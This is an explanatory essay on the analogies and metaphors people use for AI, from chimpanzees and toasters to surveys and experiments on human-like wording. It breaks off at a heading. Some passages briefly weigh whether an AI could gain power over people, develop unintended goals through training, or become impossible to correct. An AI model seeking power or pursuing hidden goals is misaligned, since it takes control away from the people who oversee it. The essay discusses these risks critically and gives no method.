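Greater ability does not automatically bring power. A person alone in a forest does not rule the chimpanzees there, because human power rests on knowledge that millions of people have built up and passed on. An AI would get much of that knowledge from its training data and could run as many copies, which would help it gain power, but it would begin in a world where people own the computers and the power stations. The break-in at Hugging Face is relevant here, but getting into a company's computers is much easier than keeping control of them when people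 are determined to take them back.

The largest difference is that AI developers design their systems, test early versions and decide whether to release them, which gives them chances to correct faults that chimpanzees never had with humans. This is a strong reason not to treat the chimpanzees' history as a forecast, but it doesn't show that AI will be safe. Anyone who relies on this difference needs evidence that the tests would catch a fault in a system more capable than the people testing it.

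By this stage the two sides are arguing about tests and training and no longer need the comparison with chimpanzees, which is usually a sign that it was useful.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used chimpanzees in a different argument. In a podcast interview, she compared developing AI with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off your face as an adult. Her comparison is about the third step and does not explain why one species has power over another. A 2024 essay criticising AI risk analogies asked why she had picked a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have done equally well.

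People bred dogs over thousands of years to live with humans, but did not do this with chimpanzees. Which animal is the better comparison for a model depends on whether training changes the model as deeply as breeding changed dogs, or only as much as a kind upbringing changes a chimpanzee. Answering that would require studying trained models. Cotra's defenders say her example shows how appearances can deceive, and the essay agrees that it illustrates a possibility.

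### Toasters, maps and calculators

Reassuring analogies have to pass the same test. One example is the argument that AI is another household tool, so it will stay under its owner's control just as a toaster or a navigation program such as Google Maps does.

A toaster is controllable because its designers gave each part a job, it does only one thing, and it cannot stop anyone from unplugging it. It also makes no plans, and when it goes wrong the owner sees burnt toast. Comparing AI to a toaster is reasonable for a product like a chatbot that suggests recipes, which shares some of these features. The company that runs the chatbot can switch it off, and a bad suggestion does little harm.

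The toaster analogy is much weaker for the systems that the argument for AI risk is about. An agent that plans, writes code and acts on the internet for hours does many things, and its mistakes may be hard to see. Cotra objected to the comparison with Google Maps because people wrote that program, whereas they train an AI model. Such an agent therefore lacks some of the features that keep a toaster safe. The safety of toasters is then no reason to think the agent is safe, though this doesn't show that it is dangerous.

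The computer scientist Stuart Russell invented a sceptic who argues that superhuman AI is nothing to worry about, because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. The analogy fails because arithmetic is not what would let a machine take over, so calculators are no evidence about a machine that is superhuman at planning and persuasion. Careless warnings can make the same mistake. A program that beats everyone at chess does not have the kind of advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees, because chess is only one skill.

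The 2024 essay objects that people worried about AI like to attack the Google Maps comparison because it is easy to refute. Refuting a comparison to Google Maps or a toaster does not answer informed optimists, who know that developers train models. They argue that training works well enough to make AI helpful and that people will keep inspecting and correcting it.

### Whether to give up analogies

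The essay mainly recommends that people largely stop relying on analogies in arguments about AI risk and argue directly from evidence about AI. Its author thinks that a vivid comparison leaves the audience with a detailed picture of how future AI will behave, even when the speaker meant only to illustrate a possibility. Speakers also choose comparisons, such as the chimpanzee and the golden retriever, for the feeling they produce.

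Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has used a comparison with evolution to suggest that training an AI towards one goal may give it others, which come to light when it becomes more capable. Evolution favoured apes that passed on their genes, yet humans do not make this their goal, and many use contraception. The essay accepts that the example shows such a thing can happen, but denies that it shows how likely it is. Ancient and modern people are different individuals who each learned from birth in their own surroundings, which is unlike training one system and then moving it somewhere new. The way a single person learns during a lifetime might be a closer match, and it suggests a less alarming conclusion. One reader replied that evolution is among the few known processes that have produced intelligence, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it as evidence.

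The essay allows analogies that explain an idea or convey a picture. It also allows using a list of similar cases to estimate a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable situations, provided that the list includes every relevant case. Such a list is hard to draw up fairly, because the estimate depends on who chooses the cases. Someone estimating how often the less capable side loses control to the more capable one could pick the frightening case of chimpanzees and humans, or reassuring cases such as elderly parents with clever adult children and business owners who employ engineers more skilled than themselves.

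Several readers thought the essay asked too much. One objected that its picture of AIs "born directly into our society" to fill human-shaped gaps made them sound like children, and so relied on the comfort of that comparison. The author replied that the passage was meant to convey a picture and had never been part of the argument, and added a note to make this clearer. But the reader had a broader point, that an open comparison is easier to challenge than one hidden in the choice of words. A listener who is told that AIs are like children can ask whether they are alike in the respects that matter, but is less likely to ask when the comparison is only implied by the word "born".

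Other readers cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who holds that nobody can think about anything without analogies. Even if he is right, people can still give some analogies less weight than others. Another commenter suggested a rule that allows analogies but ranks them below base rates and detailed accounts of how a system works. Under this rule, people may answer an analogy with a counter-analogy, as long as both sides then discuss which comparison fits better. The commenter added that a base rate deserves its higher rank only if opponents can't easily swap in a different set of cases.

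This rule suits a lay reader better than the essay's advice does. Few people outside the field can describe an AI system in detail, and even experts can't inspect one that nobody has built. One critic of the essay noted that its "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends also rested on unstated assumptions. A layperson who hears about chimpanzees can at least think of dogs and ask the speaker how the two cases differ.

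### Comparing AI with biological risk

Policymakers and researchers have often compared AI with dangerous pathogens. Manheim, in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, argues that the differences matter more than the similarities. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change little and which scientists have studied intensively. A dangerous AI could also attack computer networks, political systems and the economy. Countries have banned biological weapons, set rules for laboratories and created agencies that collect reports of disease. Manheim found almost nothing comparable for AI when he wrote. New laws could make that part of his argument outdated, but the difference in what can be attacked would remain.

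These differences suggest that AI may be harder to control than disease, and one reader drew that conclusion. Other readers questioned the biology, pointing out that pathogens can also harm crops and ecosystems and that immunologists still can't predict many reactions without tests.

A deeper objection was that nobody can say whether two things are alike without knowing what the comparison is for. Suppose someone claims that spreading knowledge is always good, and a critic asks about a recipe for starting a pandemic with ordinary equipment. The recipe refutes the claim even if AI is nothing like a virus, because one exception disproves "always". Or suppose someone warns that governments may neglect AI even after a serious accident, because they neglected preparations for disease even after COVID-19. This comparison is about how governments behave, so differences between computers and human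 bodies hardly affect it.

Manheim accepted some limited comparisons of this kind, such as the lesson from COVID-19 that people must act early against something that grows exponentially. He objected to the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens. The disagreement was mainly about audiences. One commenter had found that comparing AI to disease was the quickest way to explain AI risk to a complete beginner. Manheim thought beginners were the most likely to be misled, because experts know which differences to allow for. The electricity experiment gives his worry some support, because some participants misunderstood water tanks.

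### Whether AI is too new for comparisons

In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1988) rejected all analogies for what he called radical novelties. He argued that people can adapt old words and ideas when things change slowly, but that these ideas mislead them after a sharp break. He thought they then had to approach the new thing with "a blank mind" and learn it in its own terms.

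He thought that computers were radically new in two ways. A programmer must deal with events that last a microsecond and computations that take half an hour, a range of about a billion to one. And the smallest possible change to a program can have drastic effects, whereas pressing slightly harder on a pencil makes a slightly thicker line. To show how old ideas cause confusion, he described an oil company that believed its programs in the language Pascal wore out sooner than its others because nobody maintained Pascal.

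Dijkstra wanted universities to fine anyone who described a program as wanting or knowing something, at 25 cents for undergraduates and five dollars for professors. He also proposed an introductory course in which students would prove their programs correct without being able to run them. The LessWrong users who praised programming for its quick feedback had nearly the opposite kind of programming in mind.

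A blog post in Communications of the ACM calls Dijkstra's argument wrong and points to a growing body of research on how students learn computer science through metaphor. Dijkstra used comparisons himself, likening learning a radical novelty to learning a foreign language, and software engineers to alchemists.

Dijkstra's remedy also fits trained models badly. He wanted programmers to state exactly what a program should do and prove that it does it, but nobody can write such a statement for "give people helpful answers". *On the difficulty of really considering a radical novelty*, a reply in Minds and Machines, argues that he had overlooked a second radical novelty, programming with networks. If so, someone who learned about computers as he wished might need to start again with a blank mind for AI.

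Many scientists, by contrast, have valued analogy highly. The chemist Joseph Priestley called it "our best guide in all philosophical investigations" in 1769. The physicist N. R. Campbell argued that a theory has value only if it resembles laws scientists already know, because countless other theories could explain the same facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that both claims may go too far, but that a good analogy can be a reason to take a new idea seriously.

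It also describes an analogy that was wrong but still useful. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought that atoms give off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the light for the patterns of frequencies that a vibrating object produces. The comparison failed, and quantum theory later explained the light quite differently. The physicists could discover the mistake because the analogy predicted a pattern they could look for, whereas people can go on believing an analogy indefinitely if it predicts nothing.

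Dijkstra would have a lay reader put aside every analogy for AI and work through something like the three-word spam filter until its behaviour no longer seemed strange. Campbell's view suggests keeping the analogies and asking what each one implies. If an AI is like a young chimpanzee, good behaviour should become less reliable as models grow more capable. If it is like a toaster, a fault should stay fixed once an engineer has repaired it. A hospital manager with only an hour could not learn much by Dijkstra's method, but could ask an expert whether either prediction has held up so far.

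## The metaphors that policymakers, the press and the public use

Most people who call AI a tool or a black box are just choosing a term, not making an argument that a listener could test step by step. Researchers have collected these metaphors from policy debates, news articles and ordinary Americans. The collections show which metaphors people use, but finding out whether a metaphor changes anyone's mind takes an experiment.

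### From a metaphor to a rule

In 2023 Matthijs Maas gathered 55 ways of describing AI for the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorted them into five categories and noted what each description emphasises to policymakers:

| What the description is about | Example | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Black box | Nobody can explain or answer for its decisions |
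| How it works | Optimisation process | It may pursue the wrong target |
| How people relate to it | Animal | Who is responsible for what it does |
| What people use it for | Weapon | The laws of war, and terrorists getting hold of it |
| Its side effects | Environmental pollutant | The energy that training uses |

Maas uses "analogy" loosely. His list of 55 includes "autonomous system" and "labor substitute", which many people would consider plain descriptions. A source of catastrophic or existential risk is only one of the entries.

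He argues that a metaphor can steer policy at five stages. It can affect which inventions engineers and investors support, as when enthusiasts kept up interest in electric cars by calling them computers on wheels. It can affect which academics study a technology's effects, and which of those effects politicians take up. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines gained support by describing the injuries vividly, but this has worked less well against "killer robots". When politicians draft a law, a metaphor can influence what kind of law they choose. If they think of AI as a product, they will probably turn to product safety rules, which may not cover dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system. Finally, a metaphor can influence how judges apply an old law to a new machine.

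Suppose a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant once went to prison for fraud. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what their users post. A judge who thinks of the chatbot as a search engine may conclude that Section 230 protects the company because it only helped the employer find information. The applicant would then have to pursue whoever wrote the false statement. But a judge who thinks of the chatbot as an author will find it natural to hold the company responsible, which would give the company a strong reason to test its product for false accusations. Maas expected that treating chatbots as authors would make many of them much less profitable, because they often make things up.

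The search engine comparison has a weakness here, since the model may have invented the conviction and there may be no other writer to pursue. But a company's lawyers will still use the comparison if it helps them win. This is a problem for the theory that metaphors steer policy. Maas describes cases in which a metaphor and a policy went together, but people who already wanted the policy may have picked the metaphor to suit it. He argues about what each metaphor makes easy to think, and did not measure how many judges or legislators would have decided differently if they had heard another one.

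In *Metaphors for AI*, her Making Science Public review of recent research, the linguist Brigitte Nerlich reports that studies of the European Union's AI Act found mostly bland metaphors, such as journeys and tools. UNESCO's guidance on AI in education used livelier ones, describing AI as a coach, an adviser and a partner.

### What Americans said AI is like

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 1,000 took part in each of 12 months, and technical problems left gaps in the other four. Each month's sample closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age.

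Participants had to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and say why. The question was about how AI works, but the researchers told them that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking. The researchers also blocked copying and pasting and discarded 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, which left 11,790 metaphors.

To group the answers, the researchers used a language model to convert each one into 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar numbers. A clustering program then found 50 clusters covering about 80% of the answers. The researchers merged these by hand into 20 groups, combining, for instance, a cluster about a chef mixing ingredients with one about stringing ideas together. They then added each leftover answer to the nearest group if it was close enough, which left about 10% of all answers ungrouped. Another team might have merged the clusters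 differently, so small differences in rank don't mean much.

These were the commonest groups:

| AI is like a ... | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife | 10% | no clear change |
| Brain | 10% | no clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | fell |
| Assistant | 8% | rose |
| Robot | 8% | rose |
| Computer | 7% | fell |

No single metaphor dominated. In the Searchlight poll, 45% of people said a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, but in this survey search engines and libraries together made up only 14% of responses. The two surveys asked different questions at different times, but the contrast suggests that many people who pick the database answer from a list wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

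People can also choose the same kind of metaphor for very different reasons. One participant compared AI to a dog that learns tricks because its owner rewards it, which fairly describes one kind of training. Another called it a tame wolf, "really cool" but possibly dangerous. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* (2026), one student called generative AI a friend because it is always there, and another because its answers are friendly and accurate. The first reason is about convenience, but the second could lead a student not to check what it writes. Researchers who want to measure comprehension would therefore learn more from people's reasons than from their choice of metaphor.

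In arguments about AI risk, a genie is usually meant as a warning, like the genie in the 2014 dispute that would "know, but not care". Cheng and colleagues found that about 4% of their participants compared AI to a genie, wizard or fortune teller, and that those who chose a genie were mostly thinking of its seemingly magical abilities. Someone who uses the word as a warning may therefore sound to many listeners as if they are praising the technology.

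### Whether people see AI as more human

Cheng and colleagues found that human-like metaphors became 34% more common over the period. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend, an assistant, a child or a god, and fewer to a computer, a search engine or a mirror. The metaphors also implied that AI was 41% warmer, on a scale from cold to kind and friendly, and 8% less competent.

To measure how human-like a metaphor is, the researchers used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would replace "AI" better than "it". Suppose the model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 60% in "AI is a teacher" and gives "it" 20%. The score is log(0.6 ÷ 0.2) = log 3, which is above zero, so the metaphor counts as human-like. For "AI is a calculator", the probabilities might be 1% and 80%, which gives a negative score.

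The human-like total reflects what people compared AI to, and they may not have believed that AI has a mind. A participant who compared AI to a teacher only because it answers questions still adds to the total, because teachers are people. The total also includes "thief", the only group with a negative average for warmth.

The warmth and competence scores are cruder. For warmth, a program compares the numbers for each metaphor with those for long lists of warm and cold words. It scored "It grinds my gears" as warm, and a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave as cold. One participant's description of AI as a computer that predicts the next word without understanding scored as warm and incompetent, although it is among the best short descriptions of a language model in the researchers' examples.

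Such mistakes partly cancel out in an average of about 1,000 answers, so the monthly trend is more reliable than any single score. But the trend consists of 12 monthly averages, the last from August 2024. Chatbots and the ways people use them have changed a great deal since then, so the study can't show whether Americans still see AI as increasingly human.

### Whether the metaphor produces the trust

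After giving their metaphors, participants answered questions about how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Those who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, while those who compared it to a thief trusted it less, though there were only 57 of them. Warmth and competence predicted trust about as well as how often a person used AI did.

People's gender, race, age, use of AI and month of response together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor groups raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. Cheng and colleagues describe this total as 75% more than the first five factors explained alone. That is correct, but it makes an increase of 9 percentage points sound more impressive than it is, and nearly four-fifths of the variation in trust remained unexplained. For willingness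 to use AI, all the factors together explained 18% of the variation.

Even a much stronger connection wouldn't show that metaphors cause trust. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators may call AI a thief because she already distrusts it. If so, persuading her to call it a library instead won't make her trust it. Experience may also produce both the metaphor and the attitude. A student who passes an exam with a chatbot's help may come to trust it and call it a teacher. The researchers controlled for how often people used AI, but not for how well it had worked for them. The order of the questions could matter too, because someone who has just typed "thief" might feel inconsistent saying they trust AI.

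The differences between groups make a simple link between human-like metaphors and trust in AI even less likely. Women gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less. Older participants gave more of them than younger ones and trusted AI more.

Cheng and colleagues say their data can't support causal conclusions, but they advise designers and business leaders to watch their figurative language in case it affects how people behave towards AI. Nerlich goes further and treats the results as evidence that trust can be "metaphorically manipulated". The advice may be sensible, but a survey can't show that following it would change how much people trust AI.

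### Human-like wording in the news

In 2025, Jeanine Aune, Jo Mackiewicz and colleagues searched a large collection of news writing from around the world for mental verbs, such as "learns", used with "AI" or "ChatGPT". According to News From The States, they were surprised to find that writers did not typically describe AI in human terms.

They also read the verbs in context. A program that only counts uses of "learn" would treat "the system learns from past orders" and "the system has learned to resent its users" alike, although the first describes training and needn't suggest a mind, while the second does. SciTechDaily reports that the team left open whether even rare human-like wording has an outsized effect on how people think about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI* that critics say such wording sets misleading expectations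 and inflates claims about AI.

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (2026) analyzes AI news from Asia, Europe and North America, partly with a dictionary of words that people associate with having a mind. Only 9.2% of the articles were mainly about language models. Of these, 45.5% presented the technology as an agent, something that acts, but only 8.8% did so in openly mental terms, which is less than 1% of all the AI articles.

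The two studies agree that news articles seldom openly attribute mental states to AI, but the second found that nearly half of the articles about language models described them as doing things. The difference between the two kinds of wording matters because the basic argument for AI risk concerns only what a system does. Readers who learn from the news that ChatGPT does things are mistaken only if they also imagine it as a person who wants to do them, and neither study's count measures how many readers do that.

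News headlines may make AI sound more human than the articles under them do. In a lecture at Stanford University, Myra Cheng reported that headlines score higher for human-like wording than the scientific papers they describe, on the same kind of measure that she and her colleagues used for the public's metaphors. People who only skim headlines may therefore get the impression that AI is more human-like than the scientists described.

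### From crystal balls to funhouse mirrors

In *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, published by Making Science Public, Nerlich argues that metaphors for AI changed sharply between 2024 and 2025. In August 2024 she and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, listed the metaphors then appearing in public discussion. Many were flattering, such as the crystal ball, the oracle and the digital assistant, and the warnings tended to be vague, like Pandora's box. Their second list, made a year later, included the funhouse mirror, snake oil and the "colonising loudspeaker". Nerlich concludes that hype had given way to criticism and magical images to everyday ones, and that people had begun to name particular harms and had shifted their attention from what AI does for one user to what it does to society.

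This rests on her own reading, with a chatbot's help, and she gives no counts. The first list came from public discussion, in which technology companies and enthusiasts had a large part, and the second mainly from academic papers, many by scholars whose work is criticising AI. This difference in sources could make the metaphors seem to have become more negative even if they had not.

Nerlich acknowledges that different people were making the metaphors, and calls the boundaries between her lists "very fuzzy". Some of the critical metaphors also predate the supposed change. The "stochastic parrot", which depicts a language model as stringing words together without understanding them, dates from 2021. In the one large set of public answers, the metaphors grew warmer up to August 2024. Scholars may well have become more critical in 2025 while the public became fonder of chatbots, which would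 be consistent with Nerlich's lists.

### Taking a metaphor apart

In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) offers a method for examining the metaphors in a political debate. He sorted 685 metaphors from a linguistic database into themes by hand, compared his themes with those in 82 earlier studies, and arrived at 49 frames. Of these, 22 are general, such as WAR and JOURNEY, and 27 are narrower, such as JOURNEY/RACE. For each frame, an analyst asks what it emphasises, what it leaves out and which policies it makes attractive.

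Stone hasn't yet checked whether two people using his list would find the same frames in the same speech. People using it could also easily find too many frames. He gives "Deploying AI Safety" as an example of the WAR frame, but programmers routinely use "deploy" to mean releasing software, without thinking of war.

His examples are loose, unattributed phrases, but the method also works on a real statement. Nerlich quotes the headline "Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on a dangerous path". The wording may be the headline writer's rather than the chief executive's. It fits the JOURNEY frame, in which, according to Stone, people move towards a goal and have to steer around obstacles. In the headline, though, the traveller is AI itself, and the companies that build it have no role in steering it.

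The headline also leaves it unclear where the danger is, so people who want a pause in AI development and people who oppose one could both agree with it. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, asked whether guardrails would help if the path itself is dangerous, or whether we should take a different one. A guardrail protects travellers from a drop beside the road. If the drop is something like criminals misusing a chatbot, safety tests and limits on use are good guardrails, and companies can keep developing AI. But if the road leads to systems that nobody can correct, a guardrail only keeps everyone on it, and the remedy is to stop or take another road.

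The same rule looks different in a different frame. On an ordinary journey, a guardrail does not hinder a careful driver, but in the RACE frame, a rule that delays a company's next model looks like a way to lose. Stone warns that talk of a race can make people neglect what happens after the finish line, though he adds that races also have rules and might encourage competitors to follow them.

A listener can get past both frames by asking for the sentence without the metaphor. The literal version would have to be something like "unless the law makes AI companies do this, that will probably happen", and the headline leaves out what "this" and "that" are.

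## Experiments on metaphor and human-like wording

Researchers can test whether a metaphor changes people's minds by giving them the same facts in different words and choosing at random which version each person reads. An illustrator who already distrusts AI is then as likely to read one version as the other, which removes the main weakness of the surveys. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. Those on AI are more recent and mostly test human-like wording.

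### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) began *Metaphors We Think With* by asking 28 people what a city should do about a real wild beast or a real virus. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. If people think about crime in the same way, calling it a beast should make them favour police and prisons, and calling it a virus should make them favour schools and jobs.

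In the first experiment, 485 students read a short report about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were identical. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Of those who read about a beast, 74% mainly suggested enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Most students said the figures had influenced them, and only 15 said the metaphor had.

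Four more experiments, with people recruited online, tried to find out what produced the difference:

| What readers saw | Enforcement: beast | Enforcement: virus |
|---|---|---|
| Several metaphorical phrases (first experiment) | 74% | 56% |
| One metaphorical word, in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| No metaphor, but a request beforehand for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence, then a choice of what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
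| The same choice, with the word in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

Thinking about beasts or viruses just before reading the report had no effect, and neither did a metaphor in its last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people understand the sentences after it. For example, the report said that the city's "defense systems" had weakened, which may make readers think of guards if they have just read about a beast, or of the body's defences if they have just read about a virus.

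They also pointed out that the metaphors shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by only 8. This comparison may reflect the choice of question more than the power of the metaphors. If party affiliation makes little difference to what people think an invented city should do, many of them probably have no settled opinion about it. A metaphor that changes their answers might not change an opinion that a voter has defended for years.

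### A failed replication and a reply

In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people to choose from a list of measures and again found an effect, even among people who could not remember the metaphor. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers repeated the study with some improvements in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a group who read only that crime was a "problem", and a version of the report without phrases such as "succumbed to crime", which might have reinforced the metaphor. In two of their four experiments, people ranked the measures both before and after reading.

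None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor. The first three had about 250 people each and could have missed a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026. In the fourth, 53% of those who read about a beast ranked an enforcement measure first, compared with 55% of those who read about a virus and 56% of those who read about a problem.

People favoured enforcement more after reading than before, whichever version they read. Steen and colleagues suggest that simply reading about crime has this effect. But the first ranking was about the country's ten biggest cities and the second was about one city with soaring crime, so the change in the question could also explain the shift.

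Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). Their main argument was about one of the five measures, setting up neighbourhood watch programmes and doing more community outreach, which both teams had counted as enforcement. In 2011, 35 people had given it an average of 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). In 2014, 242 people gave it an average of 37, so most people now seemed to see it as reform. When they counted it as reform, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found an effect of the metaphor in Steen's largest experiment and in a new one with 526 people.

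Changing how to count answers after a disappointing result is risky, because researchers who try enough methods will eventually find one that gives the result they want. In this case, a separate group's ratings supported the change. Better evidence comes from another new experiment, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education, with no ambiguous option. The metaphor affected their choice too, though this result comes from the team whose claim was in doubt.

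A metaphor at the start of a short text can therefore probably influence some people's choice about an unfamiliar place. But it is hard to say how much metaphors matter in politics generally, because even after many tests of one pair of words, the result still depends on how researchers classify neighbourhood watch.

It is even harder to say what the crime experiments imply for AI. "Beast" and "virus" each suggest a remedy that nearly everyone knows, but "alien" and "black box" suggest no obvious government response. Even "genie", which some speakers use as a warning, mostly made people in the metaphor survey think of magic. Researchers planning an AI version of the experiment would first have to ask people what they would do about a real genie, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did with the beast.

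The crime experiments also don't measure comprehension. Addison's crime problem has no correct solution, so a reader who prefers jobs to prisons after reading crime described as a "virus" hasn't misunderstood anything.

### The case against human-like words

Critics of anthropomorphic language make the stronger claim that it gives people false beliefs about AI. The linguist Emily Bender, for instance, has objected to the term "hallucination" because it may suggest that a model perceives things. In 2022 Emily Tucker, who directs a centre on privacy and technology at Georgetown Law, announced that she would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". She was concerned that the public would think the technology was more capable than it is.

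*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) describes several harms that critics expect from human-like wording. People may trust a system too much and rely on it for a medical diagnosis. They may assume that a system good at finding patterns is equally good at ethical judgement. If people think that a system "decides" things, it may become harder to say who is responsible when it causes harm.

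Whether a word is accurate is a separate question from whether it does any of this damage. "Learns" might poorly describe how the weights in a spam filter change without affecting anyone's trust. The Searchlight poll found that some people misunderstand "hallucination", but this needn't make them trust a chatbot more. Someone who thinks a chatbot sees things that aren't there might well trust it less.

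### Choosing between two products

Inie and colleagues tested the claim about trust with 954 people recruited online. They invented 16 products, such as drones and language tutors, and arranged them in pairs of the same kind. Each product had one description in human-like words and another in neutral ones. The human-like words came in four types:

- words for thinking, such as "know" or "believe"
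- words for acting independently, such as "choose" or "monitor"
- words from biology, such as "neurons"
- words for communicating, such as "tell"

In each pair, one product, chosen at random, appeared with its human-like description and the other with its neutral description. Participants said which product they would be more likely to trust. If most people preferred one of the two drones, that drone would have the human-like description about half the time, so their preference would not distort the overall result.

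People chose the product with the human-like description 51% of the time, which is too close to half to show any preference. They also chose it 51% of the time when asked which product would give its users better results. Inie and colleagues found that responses to the wording did not differ by computer knowledge or education. If human-like wording mainly misled people with little technical knowledge, those people should have responded to it more strongly than others.

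The results varied by product. In the first round, people favoured the human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and the neutral descriptions of drones. The preference about drones disappeared in the second round, and with so many comparisons, a few will look meaningful by chance. The result for personal assistants is less likely to be due to chance, because about 56% chose the human-like description in both rounds when thinking of their own use, even though the second round used a different type of human-like wording. People may simply like an assistant that resembles a person.

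Someone could prefer the human-like description but still check everything the product wrote, so choices in a survey do not show whether people would rely on the product. The design could also have missed an effect on how people see AI in general. Every participant saw both kinds of wording, so if the human-like descriptions had made all AI seem cleverer, the neutral products would have benefited too and the choices would still have been evenly split.

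A later experiment, by Dorsch and Deroy (2025), tested the words "trustworthy" and "reliable" as labels for AI in cars. According to Hou and colleagues, it also found no overall effect on how people judged the product.

### The same articles in two versions

Hou and colleagues ran an experiment closer to what the critics have in mind. Participants read several pages about AI in only one style and answered questions about AI in general. The researchers recruited Americans between January and May 2026 and excluded anyone who had a degree in computing or a related field or had taken a course on AI. Of the 815 people in the analysis, 77% had no programming experience, so if judging AI risk required programming, most of them would be unable to do it.

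Each participant read a packet of three articles, seven or eight pages in all. Each packet explained either large language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest what to watch or buy. The researchers took the articles from real sources, including a technology magazine and company websites, and edited them into one version with human-like wording and one with neutral wording. For example, a sentence in the packet on language models ended with "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version and "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them" in the neutral one.

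Besides changing verbs such as "think", the edits changed how the text described AI's role. In the human-like versions AI usually acted by itself, while in the neutral versions people used it. For example, the human-like packet called recommendation systems "smart engines", and the neutral one called them sets of algorithms that companies use. The experiment therefore also tested the effect of presenting AI as an agent rather than a tool, but it could not separate this from the effect of the verbs.

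Both versions still used "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", so the study can't show what would happen if everyone followed Tucker's example. At least one edit also changed the meaning. The human-like packet on language models said that understanding them was a crucial step towards controlling future models, while the neutral one referred to making future models more reliable. If anything, this should have made it easier to find a difference in people's fears of losing control.

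Before and after reading, participants answered questions that gave 13 measures in all:

- how much responsibility for harm lies with the user, with the developer and with the AI itself (three measures)
- whether humans might lose control of AI (one)
- whether AI will match doctors and teachers, whether people would prefer it to them, and whether it will replace experts and human company (six, plus a combined score)
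- how much safety testing can achieve (one)
- whether AI is good or bad for society (one)

A fifth group read three articles about the dangers of AI, which Hou and colleagues call the Doomsday packet. Its purpose was to check that one session of reading could change people's answers at all. This table gives the average change on three measures, each on a five-point scale. A rise means more fear of losing control, more faith in testing or a better opinion of AI's effect on society:

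| Packet | Loss of control | Safety testing | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, neutral | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Doomsday | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of human-like wording by comparing the changes in the human-like and neutral groups. For language models, fear of losing control fell by 0.29 in the human-like group and 0.41 in the neutral group, so human-like wording raised fear by 0.12 relative to neutral wording. For recommendation systems, it lowered fear by 0.06. The average effect was an increase of 0.03, which is very small on a five-point scale.

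The researchers used Bayes factors to judge whether differences like this were evidence of an effect. A Bayes factor is the probability of the results if one hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if a rival hypothesis is true. For example, a factor of 7 in favour of no effect means that the results were seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as they were if it had one.

Hou and colleagues treat a factor below 3 as inconclusive, one above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong evidence. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, with factors between 3.8 and 9.2 (7.1 for loss of control). The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining measure, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

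The evidence is weaker when only the articles on language models are considered, and these matter more for AI risk than articles about film recommendations. It favoured no effect on seven of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on others, including loss of control.

A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one. Hou and colleagues allowed for effects of roughly half a point on the five-point questions. That seems a lot to expect from a change of wording, since the Doomsday articles lowered people's opinion of AI's effect on society by only 0.40 points. When the researchers repeated the calculations for each technology with expected effects half as large, only two of the 13 measures for language models passed the threshold for evidence of no effect, and the number for recommendation systems fell from ten to three. The experiment therefore gives fairly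 good evidence that human-like wording has no large immediate effect on these opinions, but a small effect remains quite possible.

### What the Doomsday articles changed

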